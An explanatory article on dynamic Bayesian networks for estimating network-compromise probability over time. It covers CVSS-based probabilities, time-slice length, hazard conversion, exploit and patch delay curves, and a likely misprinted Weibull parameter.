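# Dynamic Bayesian networks for time-varying vulnerability and patch states

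## What does a probabilistic attack graph calculate, and why does time matter?

An attack graph shows the steps an attacker could take to reach a goal in a computer network, such as control of a database, and the conditions each step needs. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain events in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. Since the mid-2000s, security researchers have combined the two to estimate how likely an attacker is to reach the goal. A dynamic Bayesian network contains a copy of the combined model for each day or week and links each copy to the next, so the estimate can change as people find flaws in software, publish ways to exploit them and install patches.

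Time matters because defenders usually have to protect things for extended periods. A hospital holds patient records for decades. The developer of a large AI model has to stop anyone copying its weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, throughout weeks or months of training and then for as long as the model is in service. A probability of compromise that doesn't specify a time period is of limited use to either of them. Still, every model that includes time contains one that doesn't, which is easier to follow.

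### Three machines and three ways in

*Measuring Network Security Using Dynamic Bayesian Network* (Frigault, Wang and colleagues, 2008) starts from a toy network of three machines. An attacker at a workstation wants full administrator control of a database server. A firewall separates the workstation from the database server and a file server, and lets through only file transfers and two kinds of remote command session.

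Singhal and Ou (2011) describe the three steps of the shortest route in *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs*. First, the attacker exploits a flaw in the database server's file-transfer service to upload a list of trusted machines. Second, the attacker acts as an ordinary user, because the server now accepts commands from the workstation without a password. Third, the attacker gains full control by triggering a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory and overwrites the data that controls what it does next. The other two routes take over the file server first, either by uploading a list of trusted machines in the same way or through a buffer overflow in its secure shell service, and attack the database server from there.

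An attack graph has two kinds of node, exploits and conditions. An exploit is the use of a particular flaw from one machine against another. A condition is a fact such as a flaw existing, one machine being able to reach another, or the attacker having an account. Arrows run from conditions to the exploits that need them, and from exploits to the conditions they create. An exploit needs all of its conditions, but a condition needs only one of the exploits that can produce it, since user access to the database server is equally useful however the attacker got it. These two rules are the AND and OR connectors used throughout the field. Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer (2013), in *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, counted more than 30 graph methods for attack and defence, most of which use some version of the two.

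For real networks, software builds the graph from vulnerability scans and firewall rules. The number of complete attack paths can grow exponentially with the size of the network, but the number of pairwise dependencies grows only with its square, so storing dependencies instead of complete paths keeps the graph manageable. In this graph, every exploit is certain to succeed once its conditions hold, so the graph shows, in Singhal and Ou's words, "what is possible without any indication of what is likely".

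### Putting probabilities on the steps

A Bayesian network supplies the missing likelihoods. Formally it is a directed graph without cycles, in which each node is a variable and carries a conditional probability table. Here the variables are yes-or-no: has the attacker managed this exploit? The table lists the probability of "yes" for every combination of answers at the node's parents, the nodes with arrows into it. Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of one complete story about the network:

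P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

The chance of any single event, such as the fall of the database server, is the sum over all the stories that contain it.

Bayesian networks cannot contain cycles, but attack graphs often do. For example, an attacker with full control of a server could install flawed software on it and break in again. Poolsappasit, Dewri and Ray, in *Dynamic Security Risk Management Using Bayesian Attack Graphs*, discard such cycles because the attacker gains nothing by retaking what they already control. This assumes that attackers never lose what they have gained, a property known as monotonicity. The assumption does little harm in a snapshot of the network, but it is harder to justify once defenders can remove an intruder.

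Most authors derive the numbers in the tables from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard that rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. Frigault and colleagues divide the score by ten and treat the result as the probability that an exploit succeeds when all its conditions already hold. This is crude, since the US National Vulnerability Database, which publishes the scores, warns in its *Vulnerability Metrics* that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". Other methods also give quite different probabilities for the same flaw. For a 2006 flaw in the Apache web server with a score of 7.6, division by ten gives 0.76. Poolsappasit and colleagues use only the components that describe how hard a flaw is to exploit, and their formula gives 0.49. Singhal and Ou use only the complexity of the attack and assign 0.2. The highest figure is nearly four times the lowest, and none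 of the three is based on a count of how often attacks succeed. Division by ten is the oldest of these methods and is still in use. *Host Attack Graph for Botnet Propagation* (2026) converts a score of 8.8 into a probability of 0.88.

With that caution, the arithmetic itself is simple. Frigault and colleagues illustrate it with three exploits, A, B and C. The attacker succeeds at A with probability 0.3 and at B with probability 0.3. Either success opens the way to C, which is the goal. The table for C is this:

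| A succeeds | B succeeds | Probability that C succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 |
| no | yes | 0.4 |
| yes | no | 0.4 |
| yes | yes | 0.4 |

Both A and B fail with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.51. Hence

P(C) = 0.4 × (1 − 0.7²) = 0.4 × 0.51 = 0.204.

(The general rule in the paper's text would put 1 in the last three rows. The table and the published answer both use 0.4, which makes more sense, since getting to C does not guarantee that C works.)

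Small changes to the structure can change the answer considerably. If C needed both A and B, the result would drop to 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.036. The 0.204 also assumes that A and B are independent. If they always succeeded or failed together, perhaps because they exploit the same flaw on two machines, a second way in would add nothing and the result would be 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Poolsappasit and colleagues attach a separate chance of success to each arrow into a node, so an attacker with two open routes gets two tries. With 0.4 on each arrow, the last row becomes 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 and the answer rises to about 0.226. The right choice for that row depends on whether the final step is one attack or two, which only someone who knows the network can judge.

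The safest use of a probability from an attack graph is to compare one version of a network with another. Singhal and Ou do this for a small company with a public web server, a database server and employees' workstations. They put the database server's chance of compromise at 0.47. Patching the web server lowers that only to 0.43, because the attacker can still come in through a workstation. Patching the workstations instead lowers it to 0.12, because the only remaining route is through the web server (0.2) and then to the database server (0.6), and the two probabilities are multiplied. Singhal and Ou call such results "cumulative", meaning that the probability accumulates over the steps of an attack rather than over days.

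### What 0.204 leaves out

In the same comparison, patching the database server itself reduces its calculated risk to exactly zero. That is correct if the patch was installed before the attacker arrived. But if the attacker broke in last week and left a backdoor, they can still use it after the server is patched. A static network does not represent time, so it assigns zero risk in both cases.

The 0.204 has the same problem. A severity score divided by ten has no time period attached, and the example doesn't supply one. If 0.204 is the chance of a successful attack over a whole year, the risk for that year is roughly one in five. If it is the chance for each month, and the months are independent, the chance of at least one success within the year is about 0.94. The number is also the same whether the administrator will install a patch tomorrow or leave the network exposed for months.

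A static Bayesian network can help a little in judging whether an intruder is already inside, because it can take in evidence. In a four-node example, Poolsappasit and colleagues start with a 0.61 chance that an attacker controls a file server and a 0.49 chance that the attacker has exploited a flaw in its remote-login service. Suppose the administrator then finds that the attacker controls the server. The chance that the attacker exploited the login flaw rises to 0.49 / 0.61, or about 0.81, because successfully exploiting the flaw always gives the attacker control of the server. This update helps the administrator decide where to look next, but it covers only a single moment and doesn't indicate when the attacker got in or whether they will still be there later.

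Frigault and colleagues had this kind of problem in view when they argued that fixed scores are not enough. A flaw becomes more dangerous as working attack code spreads and less so when the vendor releases a fix. The dated events in the history of a flaw make up its life cycle, and five of them matter most for these models:

- discovery, when somebody first finds the flaw;
- disclosure, when the public learns of it;
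- exploit available, when working attack code exists;
- patch released, when the vendor or a distributor offers a fix;
- patch installed, when the owner of a particular machine applies it.

The list is in a conventional order, but the events often happen in a different one. In particular, the exploit can appear before or after the patch. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of newly found flaws, uses a slightly different set of six events: the vendor learns of the flaw, a fix is ready, users deploy it, the public learns of the flaw, an exploit becomes public, and somebody observes attacks. CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* notes that six events can be arranged in 720 orders, though some are impossible, such as those in which users deploy a fix before it is ready.

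It is hard to establish how often attackers exploit a flaw before a patch is available. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, searched public machine-readable records for 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation and found dated evidence of a patch for only 590. After excluding dates that only reflected a catalogue adding a backlog, they had 455 flaws to compare. Evidence of the patch came first for 307, and evidence of exploitation came first for 59, by a median of 7.6 days. For the other 89, both dates fell on the same day, so the order is unknown. These dates show when the evidence was recorded, and the events themselves may be earlier. Most of the exploitation dates are the day a catalogue listed the flaw, so exploitation may have also come first for some of the 307.

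The last event on the list, installing the patch, is specific to each machine and its owner. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy leave it out because each organisation has its own installation date and does not publish it. But installation ends the exposure window, the time during which an attacker can exploit the flaw on that machine. Even if a vendor releases a patch within a day of disclosure, a neglected server may stay vulnerable for another year.

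When time is taken into account, "how likely is compromise?" can mean three things. The first is the chance that an attacker controls the database server today, which a static network can calculate if someone keeps its inputs current. The second is the chance that an attacker controls it on a future day, such as March 1. Calculating this requires a rule for how each day's state leads to the next, including the effects of patches and of intruders who have stayed. Both are point-in-time probabilities, which can fall as well as rise because defenders can remove an intruder. The third is the chance that the attacker will have reached the goal at least once before a given date. For a fixed starting point, this cumulative compromise probability can only stay level or grow as the date moves later. It is usually the most relevant of the three for anything an intruder can copy, because data stolen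 in January is still stolen in March even if the servers are clean by then.

The probability that a flaw is exploited within a single month can be far lower than the probability that it is exploited at least once over a longer period. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025) gives an example using the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a public service that estimates the probability that attacks on a given flaw will be observed in the next 30 days. For a WordPress plug-in flaw published in May 2023, Mell and Spring took the score at the start of each of 20 successive windows. The score never exceeded 0.16 and was close to 0.05 for most of the period, so a defender who looked at any one score might reasonably have given priority to other flaws. Combined, the scores gave a probability of 0.70 that somebody had exploited the flaw at least once by December 2024, and Mell and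 Spring regard such figures as lower bounds. The 0.70 covers attacks seen anywhere in the world, so the probability for a particular network would be smaller, perhaps much smaller.

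## How does a dynamic Bayesian network follow an attack through time?

To estimate the chance that an attacker will control a server on March 1, a model needs a description of the computer network today and a rule for how it changes from each day to the next. A dynamic Bayesian network (DBN) stores these as two small Bayesian networks. Friedman, Murphy and Russell call them the prior network and the transition network in *Learning the Structure of Dynamic Probabilistic Networks* (2013, first presented in 1998). The prior network gives the probabilities of the starting state. The transition network covers two successive time slices, each a copy of the model representing a fixed length of time, such as a day. Each variable in the later slice has a probability table and can have parents in either slice. For example, whether an attacker controls the database server today might depend on whether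 they controlled it yesterday and whether they have reached the file server today.

To cover ten days, software starts with the prior network and attaches ten copies of the later half of the transition network, one after another. This is called unrolling, and the result is an ordinary Bayesian network, only longer. Writing X[t] for all the variables in slice t, the probability of one complete history is

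P(X[0], …, X[T]) = P(X[0]) × P(X[1] | X[0]) × … × P(X[T] | X[T−1])

Each factor after the first is itself a product, with one table entry per variable:

P(X[t] | X[t−1]) = P(X₁[t] | parents of X₁[t]) × … × P(Xₙ[t] | parents of Xₙ[t])

As in the static case, the probability of any single event is the sum of the probabilities of all the histories that contain it. The starting state needs its own network because it can differ a lot from what follows. For example, a newly installed server has no intruder on it, but one that has been online for two years might have one.

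The first equation depends on two assumptions. One, the Markov assumption, is that the next slice depends only on the present one, so the past matters only if a variable in the present slice records it. If the only variable is whether a machine is compromised, an intruder who arrived an hour ago and one who arrived six months ago have the same chance of being caught tomorrow. Murphy (2002), in *Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, shows that if a variable keeps its present value with probability p in each slice, it keeps it for exactly d slices with probability (1 − p) × p^(d−1). So if administrators have a 10% chance of patching a machine each day, a machine that has already waited two months still has a 10% chance tomorrow. Real maintenance schedules don't work like that. One remedy Murphy describes is to add a counter that starts at, say, 14 and falls by one in each slice. The state changes when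 the counter reaches zero. The counter is part of the present state, so the Markov assumption still holds, but the model is larger.

The other assumption is that the transition tables are the same in every slice. This lets a handful of tables describe a period of any length, but it looks like a poor fit for software flaws, which become easier to exploit when attack code appears. Murphy's more general form handles such changes by letting the transition depend on an outside input as well as on the previous state. For example, one row of a table could give a 1% chance of a successful attack on days without public exploit code, and another row a 5% chance on days with it. The table then stays the same in every slice, and the input determines which row applies. The modeller can look up the input for past days. For future days the input is also uncertain and needs its own probabilities, which come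 from the life cycle of the flaw.

### The 2008 model

Frigault and colleagues applied this machinery to attack graphs. Each exploit in their model has three nodes: one for the flaw's CVSS base score, one for a multiplier that can change over time, and one for whether the attacker has succeeded. The multiplier is the product of three factors that CVSS defined at the time. Frigault (2010), in *Measuring Network Security Using Bayesian Network-Based Attack Graphs*, a master's thesis that extends the paper, lists their values:

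| Factor | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Exploitability (how mature the attack code is) | unproven 0.85, proof of concept 0.90, functional 0.95, high 1.00 |
| Remediation level (what fix exists) | official fix 0.87, temporary fix 0.90, workaround 0.95, none 1.00 |
| Report confidence | unconfirmed 0.90, uncorroborated 0.95, confirmed 1.00 |

Once an exploit's conditions hold, its probability of success is the base score times the multiplier, divided by ten. The multiplier ranges only from about 0.67 to 1, so time has a limited effect. An official fix, for example, lowers the probability by just 13%. *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* retired both remediation level and report confidence, so the current standard no longer includes even this reduction.

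Frigault and colleagues describe two uses for the model, which differ in what the user can observe. A network administrator can look up the scores but usually can't see whether an attacker has succeeded, so the links between time slices join the exploit nodes. The people who maintain vulnerability scores may have reports of attacks but not know how mature the attack code is, so in their version the links join the exploitability nodes.

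### Two exploits, slice by slice

The administrator's example has two exploits, "addusrphp" and "sunvect". The attacker has to succeed at addusrphp before trying sunvect, which is the goal. Their base scores are 7.5 and 10. Exploitability is "unproven" for both, which gives a factor of 0.85, and the other two factors are 1. The chance of success at addusrphp is 7.5 × 0.85 / 10, or about 0.64, and the chance of then succeeding at sunvect is 10 × 0.85 / 10 = 0.85. Multiplying the two gives a 0.54 chance of reaching the goal in the first slice.

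For later slices, the paper uses a simple rule: an exploit that has succeeded stays successful, and one that hasn't gets another try with the same probability as before. The attacker can therefore have reached the goal by the end of the second slice in three ways:

- they had already reached it in the first slice (0.542);
- they had managed only addusrphp (0.096) and now succeed at sunvect (0.85), which adds 0.081;
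- they had managed neither (0.363) and now succeed at both (0.542), which adds 0.196.

The total is 0.82. The paper prints only the first slice, but Frigault carries the example on in the thesis, and repeating the calculation reproduces the thesis's figures for the goal:

| Slice | Attacker has managed addusrphp | Attacker has reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.638 | 0.542 |
| 2 | 0.869 | 0.820 |
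| 3 | 0.952 | 0.932 |
| 4 | 0.983 | 0.975 |

(The paper's own table for later slices leaves out the requirement that addusrphp come first. Taken literally, it would put the goal at 0.93 in the second slice. The thesis restores the requirement.)

Under this rule the probability can only go up, because nobody ever removes the attacker. Patches do little to slow the attack. If vendors had released official fixes for both flaws before the first slice, the first figure would be 0.41 instead of 0.54, but the fourth would still be 0.93. The model accounts for whether a fix exists but not whether the administrator has installed it.

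Frigault and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic rules are possible, and Frigault tries one in the thesis. If the attacker succeeded at a step in the previous slice, the rule multiplies that step's usual probability by a coefficient that the user chooses. The largest coefficient allowed brings the product to 1, which is the original rule. With coefficients of 1.25 for addusrphp and 1.1 for sunvect, an attacker who has managed addusrphp still has it in the next slice with probability 0.80, and the chance that the attacker holds the goal levels off near 0.69. With coefficients of 1, past success makes no difference, and the chance of holding the goal is 0.54 in every slice. The same severity scores can therefore give a long-run chance of 0.54, 0.69 or nearly 1, depending on how likely attackers are to keep what they gain. Frigault chose the coefficients as illustrations, and a real user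 would need evidence about how long intruders keep their access.

### Inferring whether attack code exists

In the example for people who maintain scores, the likelihood of exploitation estimated from incident reports is 0.66 for addusrphp and 0.94 for sunvect. Dividing by the base scores (as fractions of ten) gives exploitability values of 0.66 / 0.75 = 0.88 and 0.94 / 1 = 0.94. Neither is one of the four official levels, so the model rounds them using the level from the previous time slice. If a flaw was "unproven" in that slice and its new value rounds to 0.90, the published table gives a 0.7 probability that it moves up to "proof of concept" and a 0.3 probability that it stays "unproven". This makes the level less sensitive to one unusual batch of reports.

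In one version of the thesis's model, the maintainer observes in each slice whether each exploit succeeded and what kind of fix exists. Over five slices of an example, the inferred probability that the code for sunvect is still "unproven" falls from 0.81 to 0.40, while the probability of the highest level rises from 0.04 to 0.13.

It is sensible to use evidence about attacks to update the estimate of a hidden cause and carry that estimate into the next slice, and a DBN does this well. The numbers are harder to defend. With a base score of 7.5 and the other factors at 1, the reported likelihood has to lie between 0.64 and 0.75 to match any of the four levels. If attackers had exploited the flaw on 5% of networks, the calculation would give 0.05 / 0.75, or about 0.07, but the lowest level on the scale is 0.85. The method works only if a severity score divided by ten is already close to the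 real frequency of attack.

### What the authors tested and what they left for later

The 2008 paper has no experiments. Frigault and colleagues planned to build a tool that would combine automatically generated attack graphs with published CVSS scores, and try it on real networks. They also wanted to include features of the particular network, find the cheapest way to make a network safer, and see whether a model without the Markov assumption would be useful.

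Frigault built part of this for the thesis. A program called Polaris turns an attack graph into a Bayesian network, and another called Sirius collects statistics on the results. To see whether the models would become unmanageably large, Frigault ran the programs on randomly generated attack graphs with up to about 150 nodes, because no public collection of real ones was available. The models stayed manageable, and the files that store them grew roughly in proportion to the number of nodes. These were static networks, and the simulations didn't test whether the probabilities are right. Frigault notes that there was no standard for judging accuracy, and instead checks that the static model behaves sensibly, for instance that a second route to the goal makes the network less secure. The thesis leaves trying the models in real applications to future work.

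Neither list mentions the length of a time slice, which matters a great deal.

### How long is a slice?

The 2008 paper describes a slice as "a particular instant of time" but doesn't give its length. Suppose an administrator wants to know the risk over the next four weeks in the two-exploit example. With the same network, flaws and scores, the calculated risk is 0.54 if one slice covers the whole period, 0.975 if each slice is a week, and indistinguishable from 1 if each slice is a day.

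A larger example in the thesis has the same problem. It uses the network of a workstation, a file server and a database server from the start of this subject, and assumes that every flaw has a temporary fix and no attack code is proven. The chance that the attacker gains full control of the database server rises from 0.04 in the first slice to 0.52 in the tenth. Most of that rise comes from the last step, a buffer overflow with a base score of 1. Once the attacker has an ordinary account on the server, the overflow succeeds with probability 1 × 0.85 × 0.90 / 10, or about 0.077, in each slice. The attacker therefore has roughly even odds of gaining full control within ten hours, ten days or ten months, depending on how long the modeller makes each slice.

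A hazard is the probability that an event happens in this time slice given that it hasn't happened yet. Treating a severity score as a hazard causes trouble because the score doesn't refer to any period of time.

Frigault interprets the score as the share of attackers who can and will carry out the exploit, among those who attack the network "during any given time period". This doesn't specify how long a time slice lasts, and it makes applying the score again in each slice harder to justify. If 64% of attackers are able to exploit a flaw, the other 36% presumably lack the skill or the interest, and most of them won't acquire it by the next slice. For a fixed group of attackers, the result would stay near 0.54 however many slices the model covered. The rising figures in the table make sense only if every slice brings a new, independent attempt, perhaps because new attackers keep arriving.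 CVSS has no data on how often they arrive.

### Converting a probability to the length of a slice

The repair is to start with a probability that does refer to a period, and convert it. If an event has probability p over a period of length T, its probability over a slice of length t is

p′ = 1 − (1 − p)^(t/T)

For a flaw with a 10% chance of exploitation in 30 days, the daily probability is 1 − 0.9^(1/30), or about 0.35%. Over thirty days, this compounds back to 10%, so the length of the time slice no longer affects the result for that flaw. Medical researchers use the same formula to compare studies with different follow-up times. *Progressive health states and transition probabilities in pediatric dental caries*, a review of research on tooth decay, states that the formula assumes a constant hazard, independent events, and a process with no memory. A constant hazard is doubtful for a newly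 disclosed flaw. If the hazard is likely to jump when someone publishes attack code, it is better to convert the probabilities separately for the periods before and after publication.

A common shortcut is to divide a 30-day probability by 30 to get a daily one, as Mell and Spring do with exploitation scores in one version of their method. The resulting error is small for low probabilities but grows as they rise. A 30-day probability of 10% becomes 0.33% a day, which compounds to 9.5% over 30 days, while 64% becomes 2.1% a day, which compounds to only 48%.

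A severity score alone doesn't give the time period needed to convert it into a daily probability. If someone treated 0.64 as the probability over 30 days and converted it to 3.3% a day, the model would behave consistently, but the 30 days would be a guess.

Conversion is also less exact for a chain of steps than for a single step. *A Procedure for Deriving Formulas to Convert Transition Rates to Probabilities* (Jones, Epstein and García-Mochón, 2017) explains why, using medical models. A patient can go from healthy to ill and from ill to dead within a single period, and a formula that treats each change separately gets the combination wrong. Attack chains have the same structure. Suppose the probabilities in the two-exploit example, 0.64 and 0.85, were for 30 days. A single 30-day slice would give a 0.54 probability of reaching the goal, whereas thirty daily slices, with both probabilities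 correctly converted, would give 0.40.

The daily figure is more accurate because the 30-day slice gives an attacker who needs 29 days for the first exploit a full month's chance at the second. Under the opposite convention, the second exploit can't begin until the slice after the first one succeeds, so the attacker can't reach the goal at all in a single 30-day slice. With daily slices, the two conventions give 0.40 and 0.39, and the exact answer for continuous time lies between them. A modeller can therefore run both conventions and shorten the slice until the results agree closely enough for the decision at hand. Jones and colleagues also describe exact conversions that treat the whole chain together, though the formulas soon become long.

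### Choosing a slice

Shorter slices require more copies of the network and more computation, and there may be no single length that suits every variable. An intruder might move between two machines in an hour, while administrators install patches once a month. A standard DBN has to use one step for both. *Learning Continuous Time Bayesian Networks* (2012) warns that the approximation can be very poor when a variable changes faster than the step, and that even the arrows a program learns from data may depend on the step. With weekly slices, for example, a break-in on Monday and its consequences on Tuesday fall in the same slice, so the data can't show which came first. *Expectation Propagation for Continuous Time Bayesian Networks* (2012) adds that a sliced model can take in evidence and answer questions only for fixed points in time. An alert that arrives between two of those points has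 to be recorded at one or the other.

*Continuous Time Bayesian Networks* (Nodelman, Shelton and Koller, 2013) uses no time slices. Each variable changes at rates, such as 0.0035 successful attacks per day, that depend on the current values of its parents. The graph can contain cycles, which would suit attack graphs in which two machines can each be used to attack the other. Exact calculation is difficult, so the paper gives an approximate method. For most questions about months of exposure, a DBN with daily slices and properly converted probabilities should be close enough, since timing errors of an hour or two per step are small compared with the uncertainty in the rates.

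## How do disclosure, exploits and patches enter the model?

Frigault and colleagues represented a flaw's life cycle with a single multiplier, so a patch had little effect in their model, whether or not anyone had installed it. A more realistic model gives each event its own node. In every time slice, each flaw has three yes-or-no nodes, which record whether the public knows about it, whether public attack code exists, and whether the vendor has released a patch. These facts don't vary by machine, so all machines with the flaw share the three nodes. But each machine needs its own patch-installed node, because installation dates differ. The model has no node for discovery, since outsiders rarely learn when it happened.

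Once the answer at one of these nodes is yes, it stays yes, except in cases such as someone restoring an unpatched backup. While the answer is no, the hazard of it changing to yes can depend on the other nodes. The hazard of installing a patch is zero until the vendor releases one. The hazard of attack code appearing usually rises at disclosure, and may rise again when a patch comes out, because attackers can study the patch to work out what it repairs. Lidestri and Rowe (2022), in *Quantifying the Milestones of Cyber Vulnerabilities*, think many exploits probably originate this way.

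### The table for one attack step

The life-cycle nodes affect the attacker through the table for each attack step. Here is one for an attacker who doesn't yet control the machine, with the same illustrative probabilities as before, 1% a day without public attack code and 5% with it:

| Attacker can reach the machine | Patch installed | Public attack code | Probability of success today |
|---|---|---|---|
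| no | either | either | 0 |
| yes | yes | either | 0 |
| yes | no | no | 0.01 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.05 |

The third row is above zero because capable attackers write their own code and keep it private. The zero for a patched machine is standard; *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (2016), for example, uses it in a static graph. Using zero means assuming that the patch works and that the attacker isn't already inside.

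Suppose an attacker who can reach the machine first tries the flaw on a day when there is a 20% chance that public exploit code exists and a 50% chance that the machine is still unpatched. On an unpatched machine, the attempt has a 5% chance of success if public code exists and a 1% chance if it doesn't. If the existence of public code and the machine's patch state are independent, the chance of success that day is 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.009, or 0.9%. If an administrator finds that the patch is missing and enters that as evidence, the chance doubles to 1.8%. Finding public code as well raises it to 5%.

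The table covers only flaws that the modeller has listed. A flaw nobody has disclosed can't appear in a vulnerability scan, so the attack graph has no step for it. Modellers sometimes add an extra attack path to each condition to represent unknown flaws, but they have little evidence for choosing its probability.

### Why machines should share the nodes

Machines with the same flaw should share one exploit node, even though giving each its own copy would be easier, because when somebody publishes attack code, every unpatched machine with the flaw becomes easier to attack on the same day.

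Take two unpatched machines with the same flaw, both within the attacker's reach. Suppose there is a 20% chance that public code exists throughout a 30-day month and an 80% chance that it doesn't exist at all. With the code, the attacker takes a given machine within the month with probability 1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.79. Without it, the figure is 1 − 0.99³⁰ = 0.26. The average is 0.37 for each machine, however the nodes are arranged. The arrangement matters when the attacker needs both machines, or either one:

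| Attacker takes within 30 days | Shared exploit node | Separate exploit nodes |
|---|---|---|
| both machines | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| at least one machine | 0.55 | 0.60 |

When two machines share a flaw, separate nodes underestimate the risk if the attacker has to get through both in turn, and overestimate it if getting through either is enough. The first error is more worrying because a defender may have added the second machine as an extra layer of protection.

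Many static models explicitly assume that success against a flaw on one machine doesn't change the chance of success against the same flaw on another. *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2015) is one example. This simplification is reasonable if the modeller knows whether attack code exists, but weaker for a forecast, where the same uncertainty about attack code applies to all the machines.

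### Turning delays into daily hazards

Researchers usually report life-cycle data as delays, such as the number of days from disclosure to the first public exploit. Let F(t) be the share of flaws for which the event has happened by day t. The hazard on day t is then

h(t) = (F(t) − F(t−1)) / (1 − F(t−1))

The hazard on a given day is the share of flaws for which the event happens that day, divided by the share for which it hadn't happened before. If exploits exist for 50% of flaws by day 9 and 55% by day 10, the hazard on day 10 is 0.05 / (1 − 0.50), or 10%.

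The delay curve that later models borrowed most often comes from Frei, May and colleagues (2006), in *Large-Scale Vulnerability Analysis*, who collected discovery, disclosure, exploit and patch dates from more than 80,000 security advisories. For exploits they fitted a Pareto distribution, a curve that rises steeply at first and then has a very long tail:

F(t) = 1 − (k/t)^α, with α = 0.26 and k = 0.00161

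Here t is the number of days since disclosure. The formula puts 81% of exploits in the first day, 92% within 30 days and 96% within 300. The curve is based on flaws from the early 2000s, and current delays are different. It also can't be used for slices shorter than a day, because it implies that half of all exploits appear within 33 minutes of disclosure, and records kept by date can't support that precision.

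*Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2020) proposes, as future work, making an attack easier the longer a flaw has been public, because somebody is then more likely to have published an exploit. The probability that an exploit exists does rise with age, but the hazard, which is the chance that one appears on a given day if none has yet, falls. On the Pareto curve, a flaw with no exploit after one day has a 16.5% chance of getting one on day 2, while a flaw with none after 29 days has only a 0.9% chance on day 30. The model therefore has to include the flaw's age. If the flaw is already public, the modeller can calculate its age from the disclosure date and supply it as an outside input. If it becomes public partway through the forecast, the model needs a counter that starts at disclosure.

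### Flaws that never get an exploit

Using these hazards directly would be a serious mistake, because the curve describes how long exploits took to appear only for flaws that have a recorded exploit. Applied to every flaw, it would predict that nearly all of them eventually get one. *Measuring the Risk of Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Brilhante, Pestana and colleagues, 2023) reports that Frei and colleagues had disclosure dates for 14,326 flaws but exploit dates for only 3,420 of them.

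The correction needs one more number. If c is the share of flaws for which an exploit ever appears, then exploits exist for a share c × F(t) of all flaws by day t, and the hazard becomes

h(t) = c × (F(t) − F(t−1)) / (1 − c × F(t−1))

With c = 3,420 / 14,326, or about 0.24, the results are very different:

| Day after disclosure | Hazard if every flaw gets an exploit | Hazard if 24% do |
|---|---|---|
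| 1 | 81% | 19% |
| 2 | 16.5% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 0.09% |
| 30 | 0.9% | 0.02% |

The hazard falls by the expected factor of about four on day 1 but by a factor of 18 on day 2, because most flaws that will ever have an exploit get it on the first day. Only about 5.6% of the flaws still without an exploit will ever get one, which reduces the day-2 hazard from 16.5% to 0.9%. By day 30, almost none of the remaining flaws will ever get an exploit.

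The 24% isn't a measured rate, though, because a missing exploit date can mean that nobody wrote an exploit, that somebody kept one private, or that the researchers couldn't match public code to the flaw. Exploits also had less time to appear for flaws disclosed near the end of the study. Brilhante and colleagues add that detailed records tend to exist for flaws whose exploitation had serious consequences, so the flaws with complete dates aren't a random sample. The calculation above also treats all 3,420 exploits as appearing after disclosure, but some appeared before. If every flaw without an exploit date did get an exploit, with the same delays as the others, 16.5% would be right for day 2.

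Other data suggest a much lower share. Lidestri and Rowe collected 10,912 operating-system flaws from 2018 to 2021 and found dated public exploits for 322, about 3%. Santana, Cogo and Oliveira de Sá (2024), in *SECSCORE*, cite an estimate that about 4% of flaws have public exploit code within a year of publication. Combining 4% with the old curve for the delays would give a hazard of about 0.13% on day 2. The figure of 16.5% is more than 100 times as high, and nearly all of the difference comes from assumptions about flaws with no recorded exploit.

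Santana and colleagues' scoring method, SecScore, has the same selection problem because they fit its curve to 27,432 flaws that all have a known exploit. The curve replaces the Pareto and improves on it by allowing exploits to appear before publication. A modeller could still use it for the delays if c comes from another source.

For flaws that are already public, the administrator can avoid much of this uncertainty by searching public archives for attack code and entering the result as evidence. The hazard is then needed only for the days ahead. But if the forecast covers months, many of the flaws that matter will be ones not yet disclosed, and for those the choice of c affects the whole result.

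### Patch releases and a probable misprint

Patch releases need a delay curve too. Frei and colleagues fitted a Weibull distribution, whose formula is

F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t / scale)^shape)

The scale is a length of time, here in days, by which the event has happened in about 63% of cases. The shape determines how the hazard changes: below 1 it falls as time passes, and above 1 it rises. Brilhante and colleagues give the parameters from the 2006 study as a scale of 0.209 and a shape of 4.04. It is worth calculating what these imply before putting them in a model, and comparing the result with what happens if the two numbers change places:

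| Share of patches released by | Scale 0.209, shape 4.04 (as printed) | Scale 4.04, shape 0.209 (swapped) |
|---|---|---|
| day 1 | over 99.9% | 53% |
| day 30 | over 99.9% | 78% |
| day 300 | over 99.9% | 91% |

In the printed version, vendors would release 99% of their patches within about seven hours of disclosure, which is implausible. The swapped version looks like ordinary vendor behaviour, with many quick fixes and a long tail of slow ones.

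Independent evidence supports the swap. Lidestri and Rowe fitted a Weibull to 3,161 patches that vendors released after disclosure, and got a shape of 0.70 and a scale of 42.48 days. Their patches are slower than those in the swapped curve, but the shape is again below 1 and the scale is again a matter of days or weeks. Brilhante and colleagues note that the printed shape for individual years ranges from 0.199 in 2001 to 14.04 in 2004, which they consider a strong reason to try other distributions. The swap could also explain this range. A shape of 14 would mean that almost every patch arrived after nearly the same delay, whereas a scale of 14 days would be unremarkable. The evidence is indirect, but it is clear enough that nobody should use the printed values as they stand.

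The mistake matters because people copy parameters. According to Brilhante and colleagues, Frühwirth and Männistö's proposal for updating CVSS scores automatically uses the printed values, 0.209 and 4.04. With those values, practically every flaw more than a day old counts as officially fixed. SecScore may contain a similar mistake. Its printed formula multiplies time by a parameter that the paper calls a scale, where one would expect division. As printed, the formula puts 99.8% of exploits before the publication date. Dividing instead gives a more believable 46%.

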